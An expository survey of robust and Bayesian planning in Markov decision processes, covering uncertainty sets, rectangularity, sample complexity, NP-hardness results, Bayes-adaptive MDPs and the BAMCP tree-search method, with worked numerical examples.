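Suppose the agent has seen n transitions from some state and action with k possible next states, and uses the observed frequencies as its estimate. Statistical theory says that when n is large, 2n times the KL divergence of the true distribution from the estimate approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. So for a set that contains the true distribution with probability ω, Iyengar uses the radius

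ρ = χ²(k − 1, ω) / (2n)

where χ²(k − 1, ω) is the number that a chi-squared variable stays below with probability ω. For three next states and ω = 95%, this number is 5.99. If the observed frequencies are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the robust value is 6.20 after 1,000 observations, 5.53 after 100 and 3.37 after 10. The gap between the robust value and the estimate of 6.5 is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so a tenth of the data makes it about three times as large.

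If the true model is in the uncertainty set, every policy's true value is at least its robust value. This includes the policy the planner selects, so the optimizer's curse does not invalidate the guarantee. But the guarantee requires every state-action pair's set to contain that pair's true distribution. With 100 state-action pairs and independent 95% sets, the chance of this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Raising the confidence for each pair to 99.95% raises the overall chance to at least 95%, but with three next states it also makes each radius about two and a half times as large. Even if some sets exclude the true distribution, the policy may still achieve its robust value, because that value is calculated using the worst distribution in every set.

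The chi-squared approximation can fail badly when data are scarce. Suppose a machine breaks down with probability 1% per step, and the agent has watched it for 50 steps. The chance that it has seen no breakdown is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. In that case, its estimate and every model in the KL set give breakdowns zero probability. A set that should contain the truth 95% of the time therefore misses it at least 60% of the time. Bounds that hold for any sample size avoid this problem but require larger sets. For three next states and 100 observations, an inequality that Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 gives a 95% set with an L1 radius of 0.31, which lowers the robust value in the example from 5.53 to 4.95.

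### How much data robustness needs

The radius can also cover model errors that don't come from sampling. A robot may train in a simulator and then work in a real building, and no amount of simulated data will remove the difference between the two, so the designer has to decide in advance how large a difference to guard against. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent that guards against such a difference needs more samples than one that optimises only for the simulator. Finding a policy within ε of the best in an ordinary MDP with S states and A actions takes about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

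Shi and colleagues found that whether the robust problem needs more samples than the ordinary one depends on the distance that defines the set. With total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, it never needs more, up to logarithmic factors. When the radius σ is larger than 1 − γ, it needs fewer, because σ replaces one of the three factors of 1 − γ in the denominator of the sample bound. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, it needs about one-fiftieth as many.

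The saving arises because a strong opponent brings the values of all states closer together. If nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ at every step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state's value exceeds the worst state's by more than 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)). This bound is 1.98 here, while in an ordinary MDP the difference can be close to 100. Errors in the estimated probabilities therefore affect the values less.

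Robust planning can need more samples than ordinary planning when the set of models is defined by the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (p(s′) − q(s′))²/q(s′) over next states. At a radius of about 1, the number of samples needed grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of the third. One reason is that the set includes models in which rare events are much more likely. With a radius of 1, an event's probability can rise from 0.0001 to about 0.01, so a tiny error in the estimate becomes a large error in the worst case.

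*Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Lp Norms* (Clavier, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extended the favourable result to a wider family of distances. A designer who can choose the distance can therefore make an agent robust without needing more data, but the distance should still describe the changes she expects.

### The cost of computing a robust policy

Nilim and El Ghaoui claim that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", because solving the dual by bisection multiplies the work only by a logarithmic factor. Iyengar's tests on random problems roughly support this for moderately sized problems. With 500 states, 10 actions and chi-squared sets, robust value iteration took about 150 rounds, the same as ordinary value iteration, but almost twice as much time. With 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long, though Iyengar had not optimised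 the code for either method.

Solvers have since become much faster. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2025) use the connection with games without constructing the game explicitly in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Their prototype solves problems with a million states in under a minute, and they report that it outperforms existing tools by several orders of magnitude. It handles many kinds of set, including L1 balls, and can bound the error in its current answer at any point in the computation.

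In *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, Suilen and Pérez (2026) study how hard it is to decide exactly whether some policy guarantees a given value. For an ordinary MDP, linear programming decides this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Iyengar had noticed that the natural robust version of this linear program is not convex, so the usual methods do not solve it efficiently. Suilen and Pérez consider (s,a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, as in Satia and Lave's work. They prove that solving a different linear program gives the robust value of any one deterministic policy in polynomial time. The decision problem is therefore in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if finding one may take long.

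Suilen and Pérez also show that robust policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, takes polynomial time for any fixed discount factor. An algorithm that took polynomial time even when the discount factor is part of the input would also solve parity games, a type of two-player game on a graph, in polynomial time, which would settle a long-standing open question. In their experiments, policy iteration was about 22 times as fast as value iteration on a problem with 625 states and about 13 times as fast on one with 10,000. At 160,000 states, policy iteration ran out of memory and value iteration did not finish within two hours.

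### What robust policies gained and lost

Iyengar tested robust policies on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or take a penalty and continue. With 95% confidence sets, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the nominal policy when the estimated model was correct, but its worst-case value was more than two and a half times that of the nominal policy. Iyengar suggests that the loss was modest because the two policies chose different actions in only a few critical states. The results come from three simulation runs, and Iyengar calls them preliminary.

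One of the first practical tests of robust planning was routing aircraft around storms. Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong report in *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty* that the forecasts then available to American air traffic managers detected only 28% of storms and had a false alarm rate of 75%. Controllers treated any area with a predicted storm as closed, even though many of the storms never came. The paper models a single aircraft on a 360-nautical-mile flight with a possible storm across its path. The pilot receives new weather information every 15 minutes and can change course each time. The estimated probability is 0.80 that a storm persists for another 15 minutes and 0.25 that one appears in clear air. The uncertainty set contains the transition probabilities that make 200 past observations sufficiently likely.

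Avoiding the area altogether lengthened the flight by 51.5%. The nominal plan, which used the estimated probabilities, cut the delay to 8.02% when those estimates were right. When they were wrong, its delay rose to at least 25.1%, and the robust plan had "almost 10% less delay". This probably means nearly ten percentage points of flight time, since Nilim and colleagues state the other differences that way. Most of the improvement over existing practice therefore came from planning with probabilities at all, and robustness added a smaller gain. The robust plan took 8.32 seconds to compute and the nominal plan 3.83.

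The aircraft study gives little evidence about how much delay caution adds. Nilim and colleagues report that both planners do equally well when the forecast is perfect, but in that comparison they shrink the uncertainty set to the estimate itself, which makes the two planners identical. A fair test would keep a larger set and measure the delay when the estimate is right.

*Robust Decision-Making Under Risk and Ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) compares both sides. It revisits a well-known economic model by John Rust (1987), in which Harold Zurcher, a bus fleet manager, decides each month whether to maintain or replace a bus's engine. Maintenance costs more as mileage builds up, and Zurcher doesn't know how far each bus will travel. The data are 4,292 monthly odometer readings from 37 buses. With Rust's cost estimates, uncertainty about mileage hardly affects the decisions, so Blesch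 and Eisenhauer raised the costs to make it matter. Their results therefore show what can happen in a problem of this kind, not what Zurcher himself stood to gain.

In the data, a bus covers more than 10,000 miles in 1.2% of months. Blesch and Eisenhauer find that the worst-case probability of such a month is 2.5% at 95% confidence when the KL sets are based on 55 observations for each mileage level, and 3.2% with about half as many observations. The robust policy keeps engines longer. At 75,000 miles, it chooses maintenance over replacement with probability 43%, compared with 25% for the nominal policy. For one simulated bus, it replaced the engine after 24 months, compared with 20 under the nominal policy.

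When the worst distribution in the 95% set was the true one, the nominal policy performed about 14% worse than its own model predicted. Most of that shortfall could remain under a robust policy, because heavier use raises costs whatever Zurcher does.

Blesch and Eisenhauer simulated robust and nominal policies under a range of true distributions to find out when robust policies perform better. They took each distribution from the edge of a KL set, so a higher confidence level means a larger departure from the estimate. The policy built for 95% confidence beat the nominal policy only when the true distribution was at least as bad as the worst case at 50% confidence. A more moderate policy, built for 50% confidence, beat the nominal policy once the true distribution was worse than the worst case at 20%. For smaller errors, and when the estimate was exactly right, the nominal policy did better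 than both.

Much of the uncertainty in this study comes from how Blesch and Eisenhauer set up the problem. They assume that monthly mileage has the same distribution whatever the odometer shows, and they pool all 4,292 readings to estimate it. But they size each uncertainty set as if the estimate used only 55 readings, the average number per mileage level. Using all the readings would make the set's radius 78 times smaller. They also let the worst-case distribution differ between mileage levels, although they acknowledge that the true distribution is the same at every level, because this "rectangular" structure keeps the computation tractable.

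## When errors in different states are linked

Every rectangular set lets nature choose a different distribution at each state, as in the bus study. This can make a planner far too cautious when one cause affects many transitions. Suppose a doctor does not know how frail a patient is. A high dose of a drug is more likely to harm a frail patient, and a low dose is more likely to fail in a sturdy one, whose body clears the drug faster. A planner with a rectangular set judges the high dose as if the patient were frail and the low dose as if she were sturdy. It may conclude that neither dose is worth giving, even if every patient would do well on one of them.

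A common cause makes a rectangular set too cautious when it makes some options worse and others better, so that no single value of the cause is the worst everywhere. If frailty instead made every treatment riskier in every state, the worst model would have the patient as frail as possible throughout, and a rectangular set would lead to the same model.

### Three uncertainty sets for one example

The example with a good and a bad state has this structure, because action 1 reaches the good state with probability p and action 2 reaches it with probability 1 − p. At γ = 0.9, a success on the first trip is worth 0.9, and an endless run of successes is worth 4.74. The value the agent can guarantee depends on what it assumes about p.

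Suppose p is either 0 or 1 and never changes. Grand-Clément describes a policy that tosses a fair coin to choose its first action and then uses what it has learned. The first trip succeeds half the time whatever p is, which is worth 0.45. The result also reveals p, so every later trip succeeds. Those trips start two steps later and are worth 0.81 × 4.74 = 3.84, so the guarantee is

γ [ 1/2 + γ²/(1 − γ²) ] = 0.45 + 3.84 = 4.29

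No policy guarantees more. If the agent takes action 1 on the first trip with probability x, it succeeds with probability x when p = 1 and 1 − x when p = 0, and the smaller of these is at most one half. On later trips, the agent can at best always succeed. An agent that tries action 1 without flipping the coin guarantees only 3.84, because p may be 0. A stationary policy, which cannot remember the first trip, guarantees at most 2.37.

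Now suppose p is still fixed but may be any number from 0 to 1. Choosing the action by a fair coin toss on every trip earns 2.37 whatever p is. No policy guarantees more, because p may be exactly one half, in which case both actions have the same odds, learning doesn't help, and every policy earns 2.37.

Learning does not lower the guarantee here either. The same learning policy tosses a coin once and then always takes the action that the first trip favoured. It settles on action 1 with probability p and on action 2 with probability 1 − p, so its later trips succeed with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. It therefore also guarantees 2.37, but it earns 2.68 if p = 0.7 and 4.29 if p is 0 or 1. A planner that compares only guarantees rates this policy the same as one that keeps tossing a coin, although the learning policy does better for every p except one half.

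Finally, suppose nature chooses each action's probability separately, as in an (s,a)-rectangular set. It can then make both actions always lead to the bad state, so every policy earns 0. The robust Bellman equation also gives 0, since the worst distribution for each action puts all the probability on the bad state.

### When p can change

The guarantee of 4.29 depends on p staying the same. Suppose p is always 0 or 1, but nature can choose it again before each trip. If p is 1 on the first trip and 0 afterwards, the learning policy settles on action 1 and never succeeds again, so it earns only 0.45. Tossing a coin on every trip still guarantees 2.37, and no policy can guarantee more. To see why, suppose nature chooses p by a fair coin toss on each trip. Every action then succeeds half the time, whatever the agent remembers, so every policy earns 2.37 on average. Each policy must therefore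 earn 2.37 or less under at least one sequence of p's.

The guarantee also depends on what nature sees before it chooses. If nature sees the agent's action first, it can set p to 0 whenever the agent takes action 1 and to 1 whenever the agent takes action 2, so the guarantee falls to 0. Grand-Clément shows that a nature that sees both the state and the action can harm a stationary policy as much as if it chose from the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing the original one. If nature sees the state but not the action, only the links between actions still constrain it. The links between states constrain it only if it must commit to its whole transition model before it sees the state.

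A designer can use these differences to choose a set. Frailty is roughly constant over a short course of treatment and does not react to the doctor's choice, so a fixed p describes it well. An (s,a)-rectangular set fits better when a competitor responds to each move.

### Sets that are rectangular by state

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the transitions out of each state can be chosen independently of those out of other states. The choice for each state is a table with one next-state distribution for every action, so the distributions for different actions in that state can still be linked. Both versions of the example with a single p are s-rectangular, because p affects only the transitions out of the start state.

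The Bellman equation for these sets is

v(s) = max over π(s) of min over P in U(s) of Σ π(a | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

where π(s) is a probability for each action, U(s) is the set of tables for state s, and the sums run over actions a and next states s′. The main change is that the agent chooses probabilities over actions, and nature chooses one table for all of them.

The agent may have to randomise because nature must divide a limited budget between the actions. Suppose an agent has two actions, each leading to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. The estimated chance of reaching the better state is 0.6 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 2, so the actions are worth 6 and 5. Nature has a total L1 budget of 0.4 to share between the two distributions. If the agent always takes action 1, nature uses the whole budget to move 0.2 of that action's probability to the worse state,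 which lowers its value to 4. If the agent takes each action half the time, the average estimated value falls to 5.5, but each unit of nature's budget does half as much harm. Nature can then lower the average only to 4.5, which is the best guarantee available.

The agent gains from randomising only because nature must choose its table without knowing how the coin lands. If each action had a separate budget of 0.4, nature could do the maximum damage to both. The actions would then be worth 4 and 3, so the agent would take action 1.

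Grand-Clément proves that if an s-rectangular set is also convex, some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, including those that use memory. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of the models in it. The set in which p is either 0 or 1 is not convex, which is why memory helped there. Allowing every p in between makes the set convex and adds the model with p = 1/2, which removes the advantage of learning.

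When a state's transition probabilities depend linearly on a single unknown number, an optimal policy needs to mix no more than two actions in that state. The exact mixing probabilities can be irrational, but a computer can approximate them as closely as needed. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of one half, the optimal policy takes action 1 with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%.

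A larger practical difficulty is that people may not accept randomised decisions. Grand-Clément points out that choosing treatments partly at random may be hard to explain to practitioners. An (s,a)-rectangular set avoids the need to randomise, but it ignores the link between the treatments.

Randomising also makes the computation harder, because the planner can no longer evaluate each action separately. Early methods solved each state's problem with a general-purpose commercial solver, which was practical mainly for small problems. For sets in which the actions share a budget, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) replaces this step with a few much simpler problems.

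The order of play does not change the value of the game, so we can suppose that nature moves first and tries to push every action's value down to some level β. For each action, the computer finds the smallest change in the probabilities that achieves this. It then adds up these changes and adjusts β until the total equals the budget. In the example with the shared budget, lowering action 1's value from 6 to 4.5 takes an L1 change of 0.3 and lowering action 2's value from 5 to 4.5 takes 0.1, so β = 4.5 uses exactly the budget of 0.4.

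Ho and colleagues report that their methods are several orders of magnitude faster than state-of-the-art commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. The methods handle uncertainty sets defined by L1 and Euclidean distances and by divergences such as Kullback–Leibler, and the researchers tested them on synthetic problems and standard benchmarks. For such uncertainty sets, computing time is no longer a strong reason to ignore links between actions in the same state.

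### Links between states

An s-rectangular set cannot represent a link between different states. One of Grand-Clément's examples, retold here with a street vendor, shows why this limitation matters. The vendor's manager will send her to an ice-cream stall or an umbrella stall with equal probability, and nobody knows the probability p of rain. At the ice-cream stall she earns 1 if the day is dry and nothing if it rains. At the umbrella stall she can stay closed and earn nothing, or open and earn 1 if it rains but lose 1 if it is dry.

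If she plans to keep the umbrella stall closed, she guarantees nothing, because it may rain while she is selling ice cream. If she plans to open it, she again guarantees nothing, because the day may be dry. But if she plans to toss a coin and open it half the time, her expected earnings are

½ (1 − p) + ½ × ½ (2p − 1) = 0.25

whatever p is. Opening the umbrella stall insures her against rain at the ice-cream stall. A rectangular set misses this because nature can make it rain at one stall and stay dry at the other, so the guarantee is 0.

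The vendor's best action at the umbrella stall depends on the chance that she would be sent elsewhere. If she knows from the start that she will be at the umbrella stall, she gets her best guarantee by staying closed, because opening half the time could lose her 0.5 on average. Grand-Clément uses the example to show that when states are linked, there may be no policy that is optimal from every starting distribution. The ordinary Bellman equation cannot describe such a problem, because it gives each state one value regardless of where the agent might have started.

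Links between states also arise when an agent builds its uncertainty set from data, even if the states have no common cause. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem, who developed the theory of s-rectangular sets in 2013, used observed transitions to build a confidence region for the whole transition model. They then looked for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that region.

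A confidence region for the whole model can be much less pessimistic than a separate region for each distribution. In the earlier case of 100 state-action pairs with three possible next states each, suppose every pair is observed n times. When n is large, the sum over all pairs of 2n times the Kullback–Leibler divergence approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 200 degrees of freedom, so it stays below 234 with probability 95%. The separate regions, at 99.95% confidence each, allow about 15.2 per pair, or 1,520 in total. The joint region allows some pairs to exceed 15.2, but only if the errors in other pairs are smaller.

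### Why linked sets are hard to plan with

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem also proved that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for this problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from one by Joel Goh and colleagues, that uses a puzzle about routes. Given a map of towns joined by one-way roads, is there a round trip that visits every town exactly once? This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard. The proof turns it into a robust planning problem as follows:

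1. Make each town a state and give the agent only one action, so that it has nothing to decide. It earns 1 whenever it is in its home town, where it starts.
2. Let nature choose the probability of taking each road, but require the probabilities on the roads into each town to add up to 1, as well as those on the roads out. This requirement links the states.
3. In the long run, the agent then spends equal time in every town it keeps visiting, so the average time between visits home is at most the number of towns.
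4. The discounted return is lowest if every journey home takes exactly that long. Nature can arrange this only if there is a round trip through all the towns.

If such a trip exists, the worst-case return with ten towns and γ = 0.9 is 1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 1.54. If not, it is higher. A quick way to compute the worst case would therefore solve the puzzle.

Grand-Clément notes that finding the policy with the best guarantee is NP-hard in general, even with only two transition models. Evaluating a stationary policy is easy in that case, because the agent can compute the policy's return under each model and take the lower one. But the best policy may have to depend on the whole history, as it did when p was 0 or 1, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. NP-hardness concerns the hardest problems of a given size, so a small or specially structured problem may still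 be manageable.

### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, looked for sets that represent common causes and still allow efficient planning. They assume that a few underlying distributions, called factors, generate all the transitions:

P(s′ | s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a) wᵣ(s′)

Each factor w is a distribution over next states, and the weights u(s, a) add up to 1 for each state and action. The agent knows the weights but not the factors. In a medical model, one factor might describe how the health of frail patients changes and another how the health of sturdy patients changes, with weights that depend on the patient's condition and treatment. If nature makes the factor for frail patients worse, transitions get worse for every condition and treatment that gives that factor weight.

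This form alone does not make planning easy, because any uncertainty set can be written this way by giving every state-action pair its own factor. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore also assume r-rectangularity, which means that each factor can vary within its own set independently of the others. In their simplest example, two states have the same unknown next-state distribution w. An r-rectangular set can keep the two distributions equal, whereas an s-rectangular set must let them differ.

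Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that, when rewards depend only on the current state and action, some optimal policy for the factor model is stationary and deterministic. They compute it with a form of robust value iteration. In two numerical examples, small changes in the parameters seriously harmed the nominal policy's performance. The policy from the factor model improved the worst case while keeping a reasonable return at the estimated parameters. It had a higher return at those parameters, and better empirical performance, than the policy from an s-rectangular set. They conclude that factor models are less conservative than s-rectangular ones.

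### Which sets allow dynamic programming

Later work casts doubt on this explanation. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) asked which uncertainty sets allow dynamic programming. A robust Bellman equation uses the worst transitions in each state separately, so it gives the right answer only if a single model in the set is the worst in every state. They prove that if rewards can depend in any way on the state, action and next state, only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are guaranteed to contain such a model.

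If a convex set is not s-rectangular, combining transitions for different states from different models in the set can produce a model outside it. For some rewards, such a model is worse than every model in the set. With those rewards, the Bellman equation gives a guarantee that is too low, because it minimizes over each state separately and so allows the outside model. In the vendor's problem, the outside model has rain at the ice-cream stall and dry weather at the umbrella stall.

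The r-rectangular sets avoid this result only because Goyal and Grand-Clement restrict the rewards. If the reward does not depend on the next state, nature can affect only the expected value of the next state. The worst choice for a factor is the one that minimizes this value, and it is the same for every state and action, so nature would gain nothing by choosing the factor separately for each one. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that an r-rectangular set gives every stationary policy the same worst-case value as the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

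The advantage that Goyal and Grand-Clement found in their experiments therefore can't come from the links between states. The smallest s-rectangular set containing their factor set would have given the same robust values, so the s-rectangular set they used must have been a different one. Factor models may still help a designer draw a tighter set, since she only has to specify how uncertain a few factors are.

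Restricting the rewards is a real limitation. The vendor's problem is a factor model with a single factor that gives the chance of rain, but her earnings depend on the weather that follows. In an ordinary MDP, a planner can replace such rewards with their average over the next states. In a robust MDP, this average depends on the unknown probabilities, so the replacement can break the link.

The simplest option for a planner with a realistic linked set is to enlarge the set until it is rectangular. The resulting guarantee is valid because the larger set includes every model in the original one, but it may be much too low, as the vendor's guarantee of 0 was. Grand-Clément and colleagues also mention approximation methods and algorithms for sets with a particular structure. They claim that only rectangular sets allow dynamic programming for all rewards, which does not rule out robust planning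 by other methods.

### Limiting the number of deviations

Another option is to add information to the state, just as adding "odd or even trip" repaired the alternating example. Shie Mannor and colleagues developed this idea with "lightning does not strike twice" sets, in which transitions can differ from their estimates in only a limited number of states. They later generalised these to k-rectangular sets, in which nature's earlier choices can leave at most k different sets of options for the remaining states. With a limit of D deviations, the remaining options depend only on how many deviations are left, from 0 to D, so k is D + 1.

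Suppose a shipment must clear ten ports in turn. The chance of clearing each port is estimated at 95%, but falls to 80% if there is trouble at that port. At the estimated rates, the shipment gets through with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A rectangular set allows trouble at all ten ports, so the worst-case probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If at most two ports can have trouble, the worst case is 0.95⁸ × 0.8², or about 42%.

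If the agent can see when a deviation has occurred, it can plan with the number of deviations left, d, as part of the state:

v(s, d) = max over a of the smaller of

- the expected value of r + γ v(s′, d) under the estimated distribution;
- the lowest expected value of r + γ v(s′, d − 1) over the distributions in U(s, a).

When d is 0, only the estimated distribution remains. Tracking the count d makes the number of states D + 1 times as large. The optimal policy depends on history only through this count. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that theorists have studied k-rectangular sets only for problems with a fixed number of steps. If the agent can return to a state whose transitions are fixed, it must remember which states have deviated as well as the count.

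A designer can use the probability of trouble to choose the limit on the number of deviations. If each of the ten ports independently has a 10% chance of trouble, the chance of trouble at more than two is 7%, and at more than three it is 1.3%. A limit of three lowers the guaranteed chance of getting through to about 36%. This reasoning fails if a national strike can affect all ten ports at once. Limiting the number of deviations therefore suits unrelated errors, but a cause like frailty, which changes many transitions together, needs a different uncertainty set.

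## Bayesian planning with unknown dynamics

In the example with a good and a bad state, learning did not raise the agent's guarantee above 2.37 when p could be anything from 0 to 1. A Bayesian planner starts with a prior, which gives each possible model a probability before any data arrive, and compares policies by their average return under that prior. If every value of p is equally likely, choosing the action by coin toss on every trip still averages 2.37. Tossing once and then keeping to the action that looks better after the first trip averages 3.01, and always taking the action that looks better given the whole record so far averages 3.13. An agent that knew p from the start would average 3.55.

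In this example, each trip reveals as much about p whichever action the agent takes, so the agent need not accept a worse immediate result to learn. More often, an agent learns about an action only by taking it, and must decide whether the information is worth a worse immediate result. Bayesian planning makes this decision by including the agent's belief in the state.

### Turning an unknown MDP into a known one

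An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities still knows its own belief about them and how Bayes' rule will change that belief after each possible observation. If the state includes both the physical situation and the belief, the agent can compute the probability of every next state. This makes the problem an ordinary, fully known, but much larger MDP, called a Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) calls the combined state a hyper-state.

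The usual way to represent the belief is with a Dirichlet distribution for each state and action. The agent stores a number n(s, a, s′) for every possible next state s′. These numbers work like counts of past transitions, and the starting values express the prior. If they all start at 1, every possible next-state distribution is equally likely. Let N(s, a) be their sum. Then:

- the average probability of moving to s′, given the agent's belief, is n(s, a, s′)/N(s, a);
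- after the agent sees a transition from s to s′ under action a, Bayes' rule adds 1 to n(s, a, s′) and changes nothing else.

If three next states have counts of 1, 1 and 1, each state has probability 1/3. After one transition to the first state, the counts are 2, 1 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With a firmer prior, such as counts of 10, 10 and 10, the same observation would raise the first probability only to 11/31, or about 0.35.

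The Bellman equation for the larger MDP is

v(s, n) = max over actions a of Σ [n(s, a, s′)/N(s, a)] × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′, n′) ]

where n′ is the table of counts after adding 1 to n(s, a, s′). A policy that achieves these values is Bayes-optimal. It needs no separate rule for when to explore, because v(s′, n′) already includes whatever the agent will gain from knowing more.

The equation uses average probabilities that change as the agent learns. This avoids the earlier error with the process that earns 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability X. Under a uniform prior, the chance of continuing is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after the process has continued once, and 3/4 after it has continued twice. The chances of lasting one, two and three more steps are therefore 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 2.56, which is correct when X is fixed but unknown. Keeping the probability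 at 1/2 gave 1.82.

Using separate Dirichlet distributions assumes that the outcome of one action gives no information about the outcome of any other. This assumption fails in the good-and-bad-state example because the same p governs both actions, so a planner has to use one pair of counts for both. A Bayesian planner can represent such links with a suitable prior, but updating the belief may then be harder than adding 1 to a count.

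Bayesian planning with unknown dynamics is about as old as the theory of MDPs. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) credits its earliest formulation to a 1959 paper by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba. *VARIBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier article by Bellman, *A Problem in the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1956). Control engineers studied the same problem in the 1960s under the name "dual control". J. J. Martin published the book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* in 1967, and Michael Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis developed the form of the Bayes-adaptive MDP that later researchers adopted.

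### The value of trying an unknown action

Suppose an agent will act twice, without discounting. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.55. An unknown action gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The agent's prior for p is uniform, which corresponds to counts of 1 for success and 1 for failure.

Playing safe twice earns 1.10. If the agent tries the unknown action first, the calculation is as follows:

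1. The first try succeeds with probability 1/2, so it earns 0.5 on average.
2. After a success, the counts are 2 and 1, and a second try would succeed with probability 2/3. This beats 0.55, so the agent tries again and earns 0.667 on average.
3. After a failure, the counts are 1 and 2, and a second try would succeed with probability 1/3. The agent plays safe and earns 0.55.

The total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108. The first try lowers the immediate reward by 0.05 but raises the average reward at the second step from 0.55 to 0.608.

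Neither of the planners from earlier sections would make this choice. A certainty-equivalent agent sets p to its average of 0.5, which is less than 0.55, so it plays safe. A worst-case agent that allows any p from 0 to 1 plans for p = 0 and also plays safe. The safe action reveals nothing about p, so both agents would keep playing safe however many steps they had.

Information is worth more when the agent has longer to use it. With three steps, the best plan earns 1.725, compared with 1.65 for playing safe throughout. Over a very long run, an agent that learned p early would earn close to 0.651 per step, the average of the larger of p and 0.55. An agent that always played safe would earn about 0.10 less per step.

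A supplement to *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) includes a similar choice with a safe payment of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95. An agent that started with a uniform prior and has seen 16 successes and 18 failures estimates p at 17/36, or 0.472, but the Bayes-optimal decision is still to try the unknown action. Guez and colleagues show this with the Gittins index, the fixed payment per step at which an agent would be indifferent between accepting the payment for ever and trying the action. Here the index is 0.5044, slightly above the safe payment.

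### The number of possible beliefs

Problems like these are easy because they have one physical state and one unknown number. Even with many unknown actions, if there is still only one physical state, a planner can compute a Gittins index for each action separately and take the action with the highest index. Arumugam and Singh describe these single-state problems, called bandits, as a unique case in which the Bayes-optimal solution is computationally tractable.

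With several physical states, the number of hyper-states grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put the number reachable at a horizon of t steps at Sᵗ, where S is the number of physical states and every transition is possible. With five states and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion. Some histories lead to the same hyper-state, since the order of the transitions doesn't affect the counts. But when Guez and colleagues merged such histories in their planner, they found only a marginal improvement.

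Planning remains difficult even when the agent considers only a short list of models. Ten candidate models, with beliefs rounded to the nearest percentage point, give more than four trillion possible beliefs, and exact planning must consider each of them in every physical state. Arumugam and Singh observe that the agent can stop tracking beliefs once it has identified the true model, because an ordinary policy for that model is optimal from then on. The information horizon is their term for the largest number of steps that identification can take. A problem with a short information horizon is easier to plan for, however long the agent acts afterwards. Their analysis assumes that the true model is on the list.

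### Tree search with sampled models

Since a planner cannot examine every future belief, it can concentrate on those that are likely to arise soon and that matter for the next decision. Guez and colleagues do this with Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), which builds a tree of possible futures from the present hyper-state:

1. Draw one transition model at random from the current belief.
2. Simulate a run in that model. Wherever the tree already has results, take the action with the largest value of Q + c√(ln N / m). Here Q is the action's average return so far, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, m is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions with few trials.
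3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it, and finish the run with a simple default policy.
4. Use the return from the run to update the average for every action along the path.
5. Return to step 1 with a new model until time runs out. Then take the action with the highest average in the real environment, update the belief, and start a new search.

The search saves a great deal of computation by never updating the belief during a simulated run. Sampling has the same effect as updating. In the two-step example, suppose 1,000 runs begin by trying the unknown action, each with its own p drawn from the uniform prior. About 500 succeed, and runs with a high p succeed more often, so p averages 2/3 among the successes, which is its mean under the updated belief. The actions in the tree depend only on the simulated history and not on the sampled p, so the plan cannot rely on information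 that the real agent will not have.

Guez and colleagues prove that the search converges to the Bayes-optimal decision, to within a chosen precision, as the number of runs grows. They tested it on four small benchmarks: a problem with nine states, two grids with a distant reward, and a maze with 264 states and three flags to collect. They compared it with three other Bayesian planners: BFS3, which is also a tree search; SBOSS, which draws several models and combines their most favourable features; and BEB, which plans with the average model and adds a reward bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The table gives the average total reward.

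| Problem | BAMCP | BFS3 | SBOSS | BEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine states | 387.6 | 382.2 | 371.5 | 386 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 72.9 | 66 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 32.7 | 10.4 | 21.8 | 10 |
| Maze | 965 | 241 | 671 | 185 |

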